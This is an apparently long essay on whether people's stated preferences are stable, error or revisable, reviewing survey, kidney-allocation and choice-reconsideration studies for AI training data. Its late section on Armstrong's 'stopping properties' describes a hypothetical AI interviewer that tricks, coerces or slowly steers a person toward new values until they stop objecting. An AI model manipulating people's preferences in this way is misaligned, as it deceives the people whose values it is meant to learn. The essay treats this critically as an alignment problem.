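Even when the formulas correctly show that instability comes from error, they don't show why people make errors. Political scientists have argued about this since 1964, when Philip Converse published *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*. Converse studied Americans interviewed in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Their answers to policy questions correlated weakly from one interview to the next, but the 1956 answers predicted the 1960 answers about as well as the 1958 ones, which is the all-error pattern in the table.

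Converse's explanation was that many people had no opinion and answered more or less at random. The most extreme example was a question about whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business. He estimated that fewer than one in five people had a real and stable view on it. The rest gave what he called non-attitudes.

Christopher Achen replied in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975) that vague questions were at fault. Someone with a firm view can answer a vague question differently each time because they have to guess what it means. Once Achen corrected for this error, people's views looked very stable. He also reasoned that if non-attitudes were the cause, people who knew and cared little about politics should waver far more than others. But education and political interest explained little of how much people wavered. A defender of Converse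 can object that an educated person may still have no opinion about public housing.

Three rounds of yes-or-no answers can't settle this dispute. As with the retest of AI answers, a group in which some people have fixed opinions and the rest answer at random can produce the same level of agreement as a group in which everyone wavers equally. It takes about ten rounds to tell them apart.

Boerstler and colleagues asked people about the same kidney cases many times, and far more people never changed their answer than would be expected if everyone wavered equally. That result is closer to Converse's view that some people have opinions and others don't. But someone who wavers on one case may be steady on another, so it would be a mistake to sort people into those two groups.

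If Converse is right about a question, the developer should leave the random answers out of the training data, but if Achen is right, the developer should rewrite the question and keep the annotators. Trying the rewrite first makes sense, because removing annotators at the outset risks losing real opinions over a badly written question. The developer can give some annotators a clearer version and check whether they waver less.

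### Whether a new answer lasts

*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) looks at what people do after changing an answer. It uses 183 questions about attitudes and habits from the General Social Survey between 2006 and 2014, which interviewed each person three times over four years.

There are two accounts of how people answer in repeated interviews. Under "active updating", a person adjusts their previous view in response to new experience, and the change carries over to the next interview. Under "settled dispositions", a person departs temporarily from a baseline and then returns to it. "Settled" means less here than in "settled preference", because someone can have a baseline and still give very inconsistent answers.

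Kiley and Vaisey predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

$$E(y_3) = \alpha + \varphi\beta\, y_2 + (1-\varphi)\beta\, y_1$$

Here *α* is a constant, *β* measures how well the first two answers predict the third, and *φ* is the share of the weight given to the second answer. If people return to a baseline, the first two answers are equally informative about it, so *φ* is 0.5. If changes last, the second answer predicts the third better than the first does, and *φ* rises toward 1.

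The three cases in the earlier table give *φ* values of 0.50, 0.72 and 1.00. In the 0.72 case, nothing pulls people back to an old baseline under Heise's assumptions. *φ* is still well below 1 because the answers contain error, so the first answer remains useful as a second reading of the person's view. Kiley and Vaisey therefore treat a high *φ* as a sign that some lasting change occurred, not as a measure of how many people changed.

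Most estimates of *φ* fell between 0.5 and 0.6, and 75 of the 183 questions showed no evidence of lasting change. One question that did show some, with a *φ* of 0.62, was whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews, and 147 of those gave the new answer again in the third. If nobody's view had changed, about half of the 257, or 129, would have repeated the new answer, because the third answer would be as likely to match the first as the second.

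Kiley and Vaisey conclude that about 18 people, the excess over 129, showed evidence of lasting change. That is probably too low, since the 129 include some people who really changed their minds. If everyone with a real change kept the new answer and half of the others repeated it by chance, 37 people changed their minds, which is still only 1.6% of the sample.

Lasting change was more common where something outside the person had changed or helped to keep the new answer stable. Answers to all six questions about gay rights showed lasting change, during years when many political leaders were changing their positions. So did answers about party membership and gun ownership. On some questions, including whether most people can be trusted, only people aged 30 or under showed lasting change.

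In a follow-up, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) fitted models to each three-interview group separately, which gave 536 sets of data. A baseline model fitted best in 71% of them and an updating model in 16%, while the rest were unclear. Vaisey and Kiley recommend assuming that a change in a survey answer won't be permanent.

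That seems a sensible starting point for training data too, but only a tentative one. Most adults have heard about abortion since their teens, but few have ever compared two kidney patients or two chatbot answers, and someone new to a task may still be forming a view, as the younger respondents were on trust. Also, when interviews are two years apart, an opinion someone sincerely held for three months looks the same as a slip.

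### Four patterns in kidney decisions

Keswani and colleagues studied change over days instead of years. They recruited 1,410 people to judge pairs of kidney patients in up to five sessions of about 22 minutes each, an average of 45 hours apart. Each session had 60 pairs, and the patients in a pair differed on up to eight facts, such as life years gained, past violent crimes and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order of the facts and the patients shuffled.

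After removing people who failed attention checks, the researchers had 1,227 participants. Of these, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions and 132 in all five. The analysis covers only those 404 people, who are 29% of everyone recruited. People who return for several sessions about kidney patients may be more careful than average, so the study may understate how much people waver. They may also have become unusually practiced at the task.

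The researchers measured response stability with the same formula as Boerstler and colleagues, dividing the number of times a person chose their usual answer by the number of times they saw the case. The sentence introducing the formula instead describes the share of answers that differ from the usual one. The formula must be the intended measure, because it gives values from 0.5 to 1, the range the researchers report.

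Average instability was 6–20%, and it was lowest on the two cases where seven facts favored one patient and only one favored the other. Instability was higher when people weighed many facts and when they took longer to answer.

To see whether people's overall approach changed, the researchers fitted a separate model to each session and measured how often two models of the same person agreed, corrected for chance. Agreement fell only slightly as the time between sessions grew (rank correlation −0.12). The paper calls this correlation positive, but the coefficient and the conclusion drawn from it both indicate a negative one. In Heise's terms, most of the disagreement was already present between neighboring sessions, which suggests more error than lasting change.

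The researchers then split participants at the median on each measure, which produced four groups:

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | How their choices developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More stable | More stable | 147 | Relied on few facts, and on fewer over time |
| More stable | Less stable | 49 | Started with more facts, then narrowed them |
| Less stable | More stable | 55 | Used many facts throughout |
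| Less stable | Less stable | 153 | Used the most facts, with shifting weights |

A median split puts about half of the participants on the unstable side, however consistent they are. The 153 people in the last group are therefore less stable than the others in this study, but their number doesn't show how common instability is. The measure for session models adds up the agreement between successive sessions, so someone with an agreement score of 0.6 each time would total 1.2 after three sessions and 2.4 after five. Unless the researchers adjusted for attendance, some people may have been placed in the less stable half because they missed sessions.

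Similar caution applies to the shifting weights in the last group. The researchers report a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the amount of shift, but they defined shift as a running total of squared changes, which can only grow. Models fitted to 60 choices differ somewhat by chance, so the total would grow even for someone following a fixed rule. This group answered faster than the other group with unstable answers, which is at least as consistent with haste as with repeated changes of principle.

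### Tired, or clearer about what matters

The 196 people in the two groups with more stable answers came to rely on fewer facts. The researchers measured this with entropy, which is 0 when one fact has all the weight and about 2.08 when all eight facts have equal weight. Entropy fell from session to session in both groups, while the most important fact gained weight.

When a person's later choices conflict with their earlier ones, the earlier choices are the better record if the person was getting tired, and the later ones are better if the person was working out what mattered to them. A developer who always prefers the newest answers assumes the second explanation without testing it.

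Participants' own reports don't settle the matter. After the fifth session, they scored how much each fact had influenced them. The mismatch between these scores and their choices was largest in the two groups that had narrowed their focus, because they credited more facts than they seemed to use. They may still have cared about the extra facts but stopped reading them, or people may like to describe themselves as thorough. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it disappeared when participants ranked the facts instead of scoring them.

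The timing of the answers could help distinguish tiredness from a clearer view. If people use fewer facts because they tire within a session, they should use more again at the start of the next one, after two days of rest. If their view has become clearer, they should still use fewer after the break. A researcher could compare the first 20 choices of each session with the last 20, pooling many participants because 20 choices give little information about one person. This wouldn't detect boredom with the whole study, since a bored participant would come back just as bored.

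### The effect on trained models

Keswani and colleagues also trained three types of model to predict participants' choices. Two were small neural networks trained separately for each person, one of which used the Bradley-Terry formula. The third was GPT-2, an early language model, trained on half of the choices pooled from all participants.

The Bradley-Terry network made 16 more mistakes per 100 choices for the least stable group than for the most stable. GPT-2 had a gap of only 5 per 100, but made more mistakes in every group. Training on everyone together narrowed the gap mainly by raising the error rate for the consistent people.

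Part of the gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect model of someone's view can't predict their random errors. A fairer test would score the model against each person's usual answer to the repeated cases, at least where they have a clear one.

Errors that grow with time are better evidence of change. If people's views stayed fixed and they only made random errors, a model trained on one session should do equally well on all the later ones. For the least stable group, the error rate rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four tests. But the rise was small. For models trained on the first session, the fitted error rate rose from about 27% at the tenth later question to about 31% at the 240th, compared with a rise from 15% to 17% for the most stable group. Most of the gap between the groups was there from the start, as random error would produce, and only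 a little of it built up over the following days.

Even that small rise might not reflect a change of mind, because participants who became careless would also be harder to predict in later sessions. It would help to run the test backward, training a model on the last session and testing it on the earlier ones. Its predictions should get worse the further back the session if people's views had changed, and better if people had only become careless.

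## Letting the person reconsider

When two of Nadia's answers conflict, a researcher can look for clues in the rest of her answers, or show her the conflict and ask what she wants to do about it. Her decision is a reconsidered choice, as long as she was free to leave both answers alone. Economists have run most of the experiments on reconsidered choices, using gambles and investments. People change many of their conflicting answers when they see them side by side. It is harder to tell whether they do so because they recognize a mistake or because someone has pointed out an inconsistency.

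### Showing someone the conflict

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. At age 35 they could take a safe plan or a risky one. The risky plan led, with equal chances, to one of two further choices at age 50, each between a safer and a riskier option.

The researchers presented these decisions in seven forms. One form showed a gamble in two stages, with a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance. Another showed the same gamble in one stage, with 25% chances. Under the standard theory of rational choice, the form shouldn't matter, but students who attended both sessions initially chose differently in these two forms 26.1% of the time.

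After making 37 choices, students reviewed their conflicting pairs on a computer, one pair at a time, and judged whether the two situations were different enough to justify different choices. A student who thought the choices should match could pick either option for both questions. Students could also keep both choices or swap both. The program mixed in placebos, pairs on which the student had already chosen consistently. In the first round, students saw about ten conflicts and ten placebos.

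When a student's choices went in a circle, like Nadia's choices among Ana, Ben and Carl, the program listed the options and let the student rank them or tick a box to decline. It then went through the remaining conflicts and circles again.

Two to four weeks later, 237 students came back, answered everything afresh and went through the whole procedure a second time. Their results were:

| | Session 1, first answers | Session 1, after revising | Session 2, first answers | Session 2, after revising |
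|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between forms, as a share of those possible | 22.4% | 11.0% | 15.1% | 8.4% |
| Circles per student, out of three possible | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Students revised 46.0% of conflicting pairs to make them agree, but changed only 1.9% of the placebos. Circles fell from 38.1% of those possible at the start of the study to 5.3% at the end.

The placebos show that students didn't change answers just because a researcher reopened them. They are much weaker evidence about pressure to be consistent, because changing one answer in a placebo pair would have created a conflict. A student who wanted to look consistent would have fixed the conflicts and left the placebos alone. As a better placebo, Benjamin and colleagues suggest that future studies ask people whether they want to change a revised choice back to the original.

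The fall in circles is also less impressive than it looks, because a ranking can't contain a circle. Anyone who agreed to rank the options removed the circle automatically, even if they filled in the ranks at random, so the 5.3% mainly reflects how few people refused to rank.

One result is hard to explain by pressure alone. Some questions asked students to choose between two options at age 50, with no earlier decision. Others asked for the same choice as part of a full plan that began with deciding whether to turn down the safe plan at 35. Students' answers to the two versions conflicted in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. (The paper's introduction attributes this result to a different rule, for which conflicts did fall.) Students who were only trying to please the researchers would presumably have fixed these conflicts too. Some may have felt that giving up a safe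 income changes how much risk makes sense afterward, although Benjamin and colleagues tested one such theory and it didn't fit the data.

The program also asked students why they revised a conflict or left it in place. In 45.7% of revisions, they said they had made a mistake, and in 38.4%, they said that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted. When they left a conflict in place, 56.8% of the time they said the situations really were different, and 24.9% of the time they said some options were equally good. If we take these reports at face value, fewer than half of the revisions corrected a mistake, and many of the rest may reflect preferences that students formed during the study.

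### How much carried over to the next session

The share of conflicts fell by 11.4 percentage points in the first session. When students returned and answered from scratch, the share was still 7.3 points below its original level, so about 64% of the improvement had lasted. Few could have relied on remembering their earlier answers, because about four in five faced different amounts of money the second time.

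But every student who returned had been through the reconsideration procedure, so there was no comparison group. Benjamin and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that people often become more consistent just by facing the same problems again. Some of the 7.3 points probably came from practice, so 64% is probably too high an estimate of what reconsidering achieved. Much less of the reduction in circles lasted. Going by the rounded averages in the table, only about 30% of it was left when students returned.

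A person can also become more consistent without settling on particular choices. They could resolve every conflict in favor of caution in March and in favor of risk in April. To check for this, Benjamin and colleagues compared each student's choices across the two sessions. First answers matched 68.1% of the time and revised answers 72.2%. Among students who faced the same amounts of money in both sessions, the figures were 72.5% and 77.7%. Revised choices were therefore more stable across sessions than first choices, but not by much.

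A simple calculation suggests that an increase of this size doesn't require any reflection. Suppose a student picks their favorite 80% of the time in every form, which gives 68% agreement between sessions. If a computer took the majority of three such answers, it would find the favorite

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

of the time, and majorities from two sessions would agree about 81% of the time. That is a larger gain than students achieved by revising their own answers. The calculation assumes that errors in different forms are independent, which flatters the majority vote. If students had firm preferences on some questions and guessed on the rest, a majority vote wouldn't raise agreement at all. Still, anyone who pays people to reconsider should check whether their revised choices hold up better than a majority of their original ones.

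Benjamin and colleagues looked for a useful shortcut, such as keeping a person's answer to the simplest version of a question. They were surprised to find that students didn't tend to revise toward their answers to the simpler versions.

### Asking people which rules they want to follow

In that study, people saw conflicts between their choices but were never told the rule those choices broke. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) started with the rules. They used colored circles to describe six rules of rational choice and asked people whether they wanted each rule to make a decision for them. Under one rule, for example, someone who chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A over C. Real money depended on the answers. People accepted these rules about 85% of the time, but accepted control rules that gave the opposite instructions, such as C over A, only about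 10% of the time.

People then chose between gambles, and they broke the rules they had accepted about as often as the ones they had turned down. When Nielsen and Rehbeck showed people a choice that broke a rule they had accepted, people changed the choice 47% of the time, gave up the rule 13% of the time, and left the conflict unresolved just over a third of the time. Nielsen and Rehbeck interpret these changed choices as mistakes by the person's own standards.

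Benjamin and colleagues object that a simple rule is easy to like when nobody mentions a reason to break it. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, built a study around that objection. One of their questions offered these two lotteries, with the chance of each outcome at the top:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
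| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but the first has a 42% chance of €9 and the second only 38%. The first is better by a rule that 83% of participants accepted. Yet anyone who takes it might get the outcome in the last column, winning nothing and knowing that the other lottery would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret has a reason to take the second.

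Herweg and colleagues called the rules "choice assistants" and dropped the control rules, whose presence may have made the ordinary rules look better by comparison. They also let everyone, including people who had turned a rule down, review all their choices. Acceptance averaged 61% and ranged from 40% to 83% across four rules. The researchers classified a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and as intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. By this standard, about 70% of the clear-cut violations were intentional.

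Much of the difference from the earlier study comes from whom the researchers counted. When Herweg and colleagues excluded people who had turned a rule down at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule. Someone who never accepted a rule can hardly have broken it by mistake, so it makes sense to include them. But Herweg and colleagues' classification is lopsided too. People had to go back and change something to count as having made a mistake, while those who had turned a rule down at the start counted as breaking it on purpose if they left everything as it was. In about 71% of the intentional cases, the person hadn't changed their mind about the rule, so bored participants who clicked through the last stage would look much like people with firm convictions.

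Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data, giving each person and rule more equal weight and allowing for the relation between one person's answers. Overall, people still corrected violations of the ordinary rules more often than violations of the control rules. But the difference was clear for only two of the six rules when each was considered separately. One forbids circular choices, and the other requires a person who picks A from a set of three to pick A again when only A and B are available.

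Bayle and colleagues conclude that people don't see violations of the other four rules as mistakes. The data don't fully support this conclusion, because so few people accepted the control rules that there was often little to compare. For one of the four, only 5% had accepted the control version.

Bayle and colleagues then tested the A-and-B rule again online with 451 people. A developer could see this rule broken when an annotator picks answer A from three candidates but prefers B once the third is gone. People who had accepted the rule and then broken it corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for the control rule. The difference held up, but both rates were lower than the 71% and 17% in Nielsen and Rehbeck's laboratory. Bayle and colleagues had changed some of the lotteries, and their online participants may have paid less attention, since 51% of them accepted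 the control rule as well. Even so, we can't use a correction rate that varies this much to estimate how many of people's inconsistencies are mistakes in general.

The evidence is weakest for the independence rule, under which adding the same extra prospect to two gambles shouldn't change which one a person prefers. In 1974 Slovic and Tversky gave people arguments for and against the rule, and many kept breaking it. Two recent studies by Humphrey and Kruse, which Bayle and colleagues summarize, found the same with larger samples.

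A developer shouldn't automatically correct inconsistent preferences in training data on the assumption that people would approve of the corrections. People are often willing to fix circular preferences once they notice them, but when their choice changes with how the options are described, the change may reflect a difference they care about.

### Pressure to look consistent

Participants in any of these experiments might guess what the researcher hopes for and provide it, which economists call an experimenter demand effect. It is a particular problem here because the researcher has to point out a conflict before anyone can reconsider it, and pointing it out suggests that something is wrong. In a 1968 study, Kenneth MacCrimmon discussed the rules of rational choice with business executives for about half an hour before letting them revise their choices. Most ended up following the rules,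 but later researchers worried that MacCrimmon had steered the executives during the conversation.

More recent designs reduce the pressure in different ways, and each leaves some of it in place:

| Study | What reduces the pressure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Slovic and Tversky | Arguments on both sides | One argument may be more persuasive than the other |
| Benjamin and colleagues | Placebos, and the option to keep or swap both choices | The word "but" between the two choices, and the same letters for matching options |
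| Nielsen and Rehbeck | Real money, control rules, and the option to drop a rule | Participants learn that their choices were inconsistent with a rule |
| Herweg and colleagues | Neutral wording, and a review of all choices | People can finish without changing anything |

Benjamin and colleagues later noticed the problems with their wording and recommend replacing "but" with "and". They also asked students directly about pressure, and students said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted in 0.6% of revisions and 2.6% of refusals to revise. That is mildly reassuring, though a student who wanted to please the researchers probably wouldn't admit it.

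Nielsen and Rehbeck's online study gives another reason for caution. People who changed their choices to follow a rule did so very quickly, and they tended to score lower on a test of whether someone stops to question a tempting wrong answer. Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest that the speed may be a sign of a strong preference, but it could equally mean that people went along with the rule without thinking much about it.

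Paid annotators are under more pressure than students. If their future work depends on a consistency score, they have a financial reason to make their answers match. A developer who wants honest revisions should tell annotators that leaving conflicting answers unchanged won't affect their pay, and make sure this is true. The developer could also vary the pressure deliberately, by telling one group that many people keep both answers and another group that many people change one. If revision rates differ greatly between the groups, the revisions aren't a reliable guide to what anyone prefers.

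### What low confidence means

Reconsidering takes time, so a developer might prefer to reopen only the doubtful choices. One way to find them is to ask people how confident they are. Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, tested this in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if someone with the same information and goals, but flawless reasoning, would choose differently.

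Participants chose between safer and riskier payments. The researchers set the amounts so that someone who cared only about the average payment would take the safer option half the time. When that option involved no risk, people took it about three-quarters of the time. Bernheim and colleagues used three methods to find out whether this caution was a preference or an error.

| Method | Finding | What it implies about caution |
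|---|---|---|
| Check whether people can fill in a table of possible payments | People who filled it in correctly took the safe option 75% of the time, and the others 67% | Not an error |
| Ask people how confident they are | People took the safe option in 78% of their more confident choices and 43% of their less confident ones | Not an error, but taking the risk may be |
| Look for the same pattern in similar tasks with no risk | People also favored the option that looked "safe" when another paid more for certain | An error |

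The last two methods lead to opposite conclusions about the same behavior, so a developer would throw out different data depending on which one they used. The comprehension check missed about a quarter of the errors in the tasks without risk, where one answer was objectively right.

To find out what people meant by low confidence, Bernheim and colleagues ran a further experiment with 600 people. They described eight possible reasons, with an example of each, and asked people to rate how well each explained their own doubts. For risky choices, the most common top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly, which ranked first or tied for first in 50% of cases. Others were torn between different ways of thinking about what they wanted, or found the two options almost equally good. A top-rated reason suggested that the person might have chosen wrongly, such as by misunderstanding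 the options or using an unreliable shortcut, in only 22% of cases, compared with 52% in the tasks without risk.

The 22% rose to 38% when the confidence question instead asked people how certain they were that they had made their best decision. These figures rely on people's explanations of their own doubts, and Wu's participants showed how easily people can explain a choice they never made. But if we don't trust people to say why they are unsure, we also can't assume that their low confidence means they made a mistake.

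Someone choosing which of two patients should get a kidney may be unsure because they don't know which transplant will succeed, because they think the patients are equally deserving, or because they've lost track of what a number in the question meant. Only the last is a reason to show them the question again with a clearer explanation. If they think the patients are equally deserving, the developer should record a tie. If they don't know which transplant will succeed, their choice may still be sound. A single confidence score doesn't distinguish between these reasons, so it's worth asking people why they're unsure before deciding which questions to reopen.

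### More time, written reasons and discussion

A researcher can also encourage people to think again without pointing out a conflict. The evidence that this works is mixed. In one experiment that Benjamin and colleagues review, people had 20 seconds to keep changing their choice. Adding a clearly inferior option made them more likely to choose the option it resembled at first, but the effect had disappeared by their final choices. In another, by Breig and Feldman, people made 25 risky choices twice and then had a chance to revise some of them. A score for consistency with standard theory rose from 0.676 to 0.761, closing about a quarter of the gap to a perfect score of 1.

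Extra time probably helps most when a first impression is misleading. It won't do much for someone who has already thought about a close choice and still can't decide. Researchers need to control how much time people get, instead of measuring how long they choose to take. Slower answers were less stable in the kidney studies, probably because the cases were harder and not because longer thinking made the answers worse.

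Asking people to write down their reasons before choosing has had uneven results. In one experiment, it stopped people's choices from depending on whether a program was described by lives saved or lives lost, but in three later experiments it only reduced such effects. Benjamin and colleagues also cite research in which explaining made people worse at tasks that are hard to put into words. Asking annotators to explain their preferences about the tone or humor of an AI's answers could similarly lead them to abandon sound reactions.

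Deliberative polling has people reconsider their opinions together. A representative sample answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in moderated small groups, and answers the survey again. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) cites the method in arguing that reflection leads to better-defined preferences. The second survey can show only whether opinions changed, so researchers need to ask again several months later to learn whether the new opinions last.

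Kiley and Vaisey's test is a good way to check whether people's changes of mind last. If 80 of 100 people who switched sides during a deliberative poll still hold the new view a year later, well above the 50 expected from random wavering, many of the changes have probably lasted. The researchers should also survey similar people who didn't attend, because a year of news can change opinions too. Even a lasting change could come from wanting to agree with the group, so it's worth checking whether groups that started with different majorities end up with similar views.

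### A conversation before the reward model

Blair and colleagues built reflection into the training process. Their system has a language model interview a person about how an AI agent should behave, then uses the conversation to judge new examples of behavior in that person's place.

In the larger of their two studies, 21 participants defined "respectful" behavior for an agent that collects apples on a small grid, where other agents have their own orchards. Each participant looked at a few varied examples and explained what was or wasn't respectful about them. The language model then guessed which features the person was relying on and suggested others to consider, such as whether the agent picks up garbage before taking apples. If this changed the person's view, they went back over the examples. Once they confirmed that their view was stable, the system asked about the example it was least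 sure of.

The researchers compared the finished model with a version that had the participants' explanations but not the reflective conversation. On examples the participants had labeled, the finished model scored 68% and the other version scored 59%. In a second study, in which nine people judged dilemmas for self-driving cars, the scores were 65% and 53%.

These gains don't necessarily show that people's preferences became more settled. The reflective version had more text about what each person cared about, which would help a language model even if the person's views hadn't changed. In the self-driving study, a small neural network trained on 30 labels per person reached 79%, so a developer who can collect more labels may do better without the conversation.

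The interviews suggest some people were still forming their views. Several participants said the system's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect meant, and seven of the 21 went back over the examples. In the self-driving study, only one of the nine participants went back, perhaps because people already have firmer opinions about traffic accidents than about apples on a grid.

Blair and colleagues' procedure lets people keep revising until they say their view is stable. To save time, though, the studies allowed only one round of revision, and participants didn't come back on a later day. Someone may say their view is stable only because they want to move on to the next part. The test labels also came after the conversation, so if the system had talked someone into a new definition of respect, both the model and the labels would reflect it.

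### Revisions that converge

People's revisions are converging if they need to make fewer each time and keep arriving at the same choices. The number of conflicts left at the end of a session is a poor measure of this, because people have just spent an hour removing them. Their first answers in the next session are more informative. For the returning students in Benjamin and colleagues' study, conflicts in first answers fell from 22.4% in the first session to 15.1% in the second. If they fell by the same proportion again, a third session would start at about 10%, but they might equally stay at 15%. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that their eight rounds of reconsideration weren't enough for convergence.

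To test whether reconsidering helps, a researcher could have an annotator review only some conflicts. Suppose an annotator's answers to 80 questions conflict between two forms. The researcher shows the annotator only 40 of these conflicts, chosen at random. Two weeks later, the annotator answers all 80 questions again in both forms. If the two forms now agree on 30 of the 40 reviewed questions and 20 of the other 40, the difference is 25 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11. Reconsidering probably made the difference, since ordinary practice would have helped both sets equally. The new answers to the reviewed questions should also match the annotator's revised choices better than the original ones, which the researcher can check.

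Totals can stay the same while individuals go back and forth, as when half the annotators switch from A to B in one round and the other half switch from B to A. The researcher therefore has to follow each person's choices and count how often that person reverses an earlier revision. Someone who chooses A, then B, then A again hasn't converged, even if each set of answers is consistent. Showing the conflicts in a different order to different people, or to the same person on different days, also helps, since Nadia's ranking of three patients depended on which pair she considered first.

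Some conflicts may remain after someone has finished reconsidering. A student who twice says that giving up a safe income justifies a different choice, and means the same thing both times, has a settled preference that breaks a rule. A developer should look more closely at people who refuse to rank a set of options. Among students who left a circle in place, 20.0% said they really preferred the options in a circle, and 45.6% said they didn't know what they preferred. The first group's preferences may be as settled as they will ever be. The second group haven't made up their minds, so a developer shouldn't record a preference for them yet.

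## Checking whether the questioning itself produced the agreement

Suppose Nadia discusses her kidney choices with an AI interviewer, revises a few in each session, and by the fifth session wants to change nothing. She may have worked out what she thinks. But she would also stop revising if the interviewer had talked her into a different view, or if she had got tired of defending her own. In all three cases, her answers would be consistent and she would say she is happy with them. Wu's choice-blindness experiment suggests that her own explanation won't show which of these happened, so a researcher has to look at how she reached her final answers.

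### A rule that looks only at the end

Stuart Armstrong makes a general version of this argument in *Values determined by "stopping" properties*. Many proposals for working out what people value describe a process of change and a condition for ending it, usually that nobody wants further change. Armstrong calls this condition local because it depends only on the state the process has reached, not on where it began.

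In one of his examples, lotus-eaters pursue pleasure into a stupor they don't want to wake from, and they meet the condition. The "mindless outsourcers", who deleted their own identities under pressure from competition, also meet it because nobody is left to object. An AI that learns preferences by asking questions meets the condition once the person gives a final answer, even if the AI tricked or forced them into it.

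Armstrong uses a game to show how far such a process can drift. Two players each name a number between 0 and 1,000,000. The player with the highest number gets that many euros, and a player with the strictly lowest number gets that many plus two. Both start at 1,000,000 and take turns adjusting their numbers until neither wants to change. Armstrong says that if they are greedy and look only one move ahead, one drops to 999,999, the other to 999,998, and so on until one is at 1 and the other at 0.

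The rules as worded don't quite produce this slide. The first player gains by dropping, because 999,999 plus two is 1,000,001. But the other player still gets €1,000,000 for the higher number, and would get the same by moving to 999,998. The argument works if both players are paid according to the lower number and whoever named it also gets the two-euro bonus. Now the first drop leaves the other player with €999,999, and moving to 999,998 raises that to €1,000,000. Each later move also gains the player who makes it one euro. After a million moves they stop. One then gets €2 and the other gets nothing, instead of the million each they had at the start. They would end with the same amounts if they had started at a billion.

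The players lose because they keep undercutting each other. Someone revising her own answers has no opponent, but she can still drift in small steps. Suppose that in every session the interviewer gives Nadia one more reason to care about drinking, and each time she weighs drinking a little more heavily. Each change seems reasonable to her. After thirty sessions she gives the kidney to an 80-year-old who never drinks rather than to a 30-year-old who has a glass of wine with dinner. She would have called that choice absurd at the start, but now she wouldn't change it.

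### Tying the answer to its starting point

Armstrong considers three ways to limit drift. One is to penalize the process for moving far from the person's initial values. Those values are vague, but he thinks we can still say that some outcomes are farther from them than others. A world run by a paperclip-maker is very far away, and one where recognizable humans do recognizably human things is much closer.

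He also suggests removing the AI's ability to steer. This is a partial remedy, because the person still drifts, though at random rather than in a direction the AI chooses. Random drift also tends to take them less far. A hundred equal steps in one direction take a person 100 steps from the start, while a hundred steps that each go forward or back at random typically take them about 10.

The remaining idea is to limit the AI's methods, for example by forbidding coercion or allowing only relaxed conversation. Armstrong doubts this would work. We would need to define "coercion" and "relaxed conversation", and if we could do that, we would already be closer to solving the problem directly. Such limits are also based on our experience with other people, who can't easily change our core values by talking to us, but a very powerful AI might be able to.

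A commenter objected to the penalty for distance, pointing out that distant values need not be bad. The commenter cared a lot about reducing intense suffering and wouldn't want that to change. But they would be fine with their descendants replacing literature, democracy and even the human species with something incomprehensible, as long as the descendants were happy and didn't suffer much. Someone replied by asking in what sense the commenter held those other values at all. Some turned out to be means to an end, and others were things the commenter wanted to experience in their own lifetime but didn't need to last beyond it.

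The same discussion produced a measure of distance that takes account of this. It uses the old values to judge what happens when someone acts on the new ones:

$$d(U,V) = E_U(U) - E_V(U)$$

Here *U* stands for the old values and *V* for the new, and $E_V(U)$ is how well we expect things to go, judged by the old values, when someone pursues the new ones. Suppose one participant in the kidney survey reverses ten choices between patients whose original scores were 0.1 apart. By the original scores, the total loss is 10 × 0.1, or 1. Another participant reverses only two choices, but between patients whose scores were 3 apart, so the loss is 6 and this participant has moved much farther from the old values despite changing fewer answers.

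A large distance is worth investigating, but it doesn't show that anything went wrong. The participant who misread "years on the waiting list" should move a long way once they understand the line. Armstrong's own test is whether people could accept the outcome by the values they hold today, even if parts of it seem odd. A researcher could apply it by asking Nadia before the first session which results she would consider absurd, then checking her final answers against that list.

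### Preferences that adapt to what is available

A preference can also be stable because the person has given up on the alternative. In the fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster, who discussed the fable in *Sour Grapes* (1983), called such preferences adaptive. The fox would give the same answer if it were asked again, asked in different words or invited to reconsider. Elster distinguished adaptation from learning by what happens when the option becomes available. If the grapes come within reach, the fox may want them after all, while an animal that has tasted them and disliked them will still refuse.

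Something similar could happen to an annotator who likes short answers but spends a month comparing pairs of long ones. Caring about length is pointless there, so the annotator stops noticing it and chooses by tone. The choices are repeatable, and the annotator may sincerely say that length doesn't matter. To test this, a developer could pair a short answer with a long one in some comparisons. If the annotator reliably picks the short answer when tone is equal, the indifference probably came from having had only long answers to choose from.

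The questioning itself can also produce agreement. If an interviewer challenges one of Nadia's answers in every session, dropping that answer may be the easiest way for her to finish.

Adapted preferences can be legitimate. If a pianist loses the use of a hand and comes to love teaching, nobody should discount that preference because it began with a lost option. Preferences shaped by unfair limits are harder to judge. *Constructive Alignment* cites feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work and care, and how much they stand up for themselves. Researchers can reopen an option and see what people do, but a short study may end before people start to want something they long ago stopped expecting.

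### How far a conversation moves people

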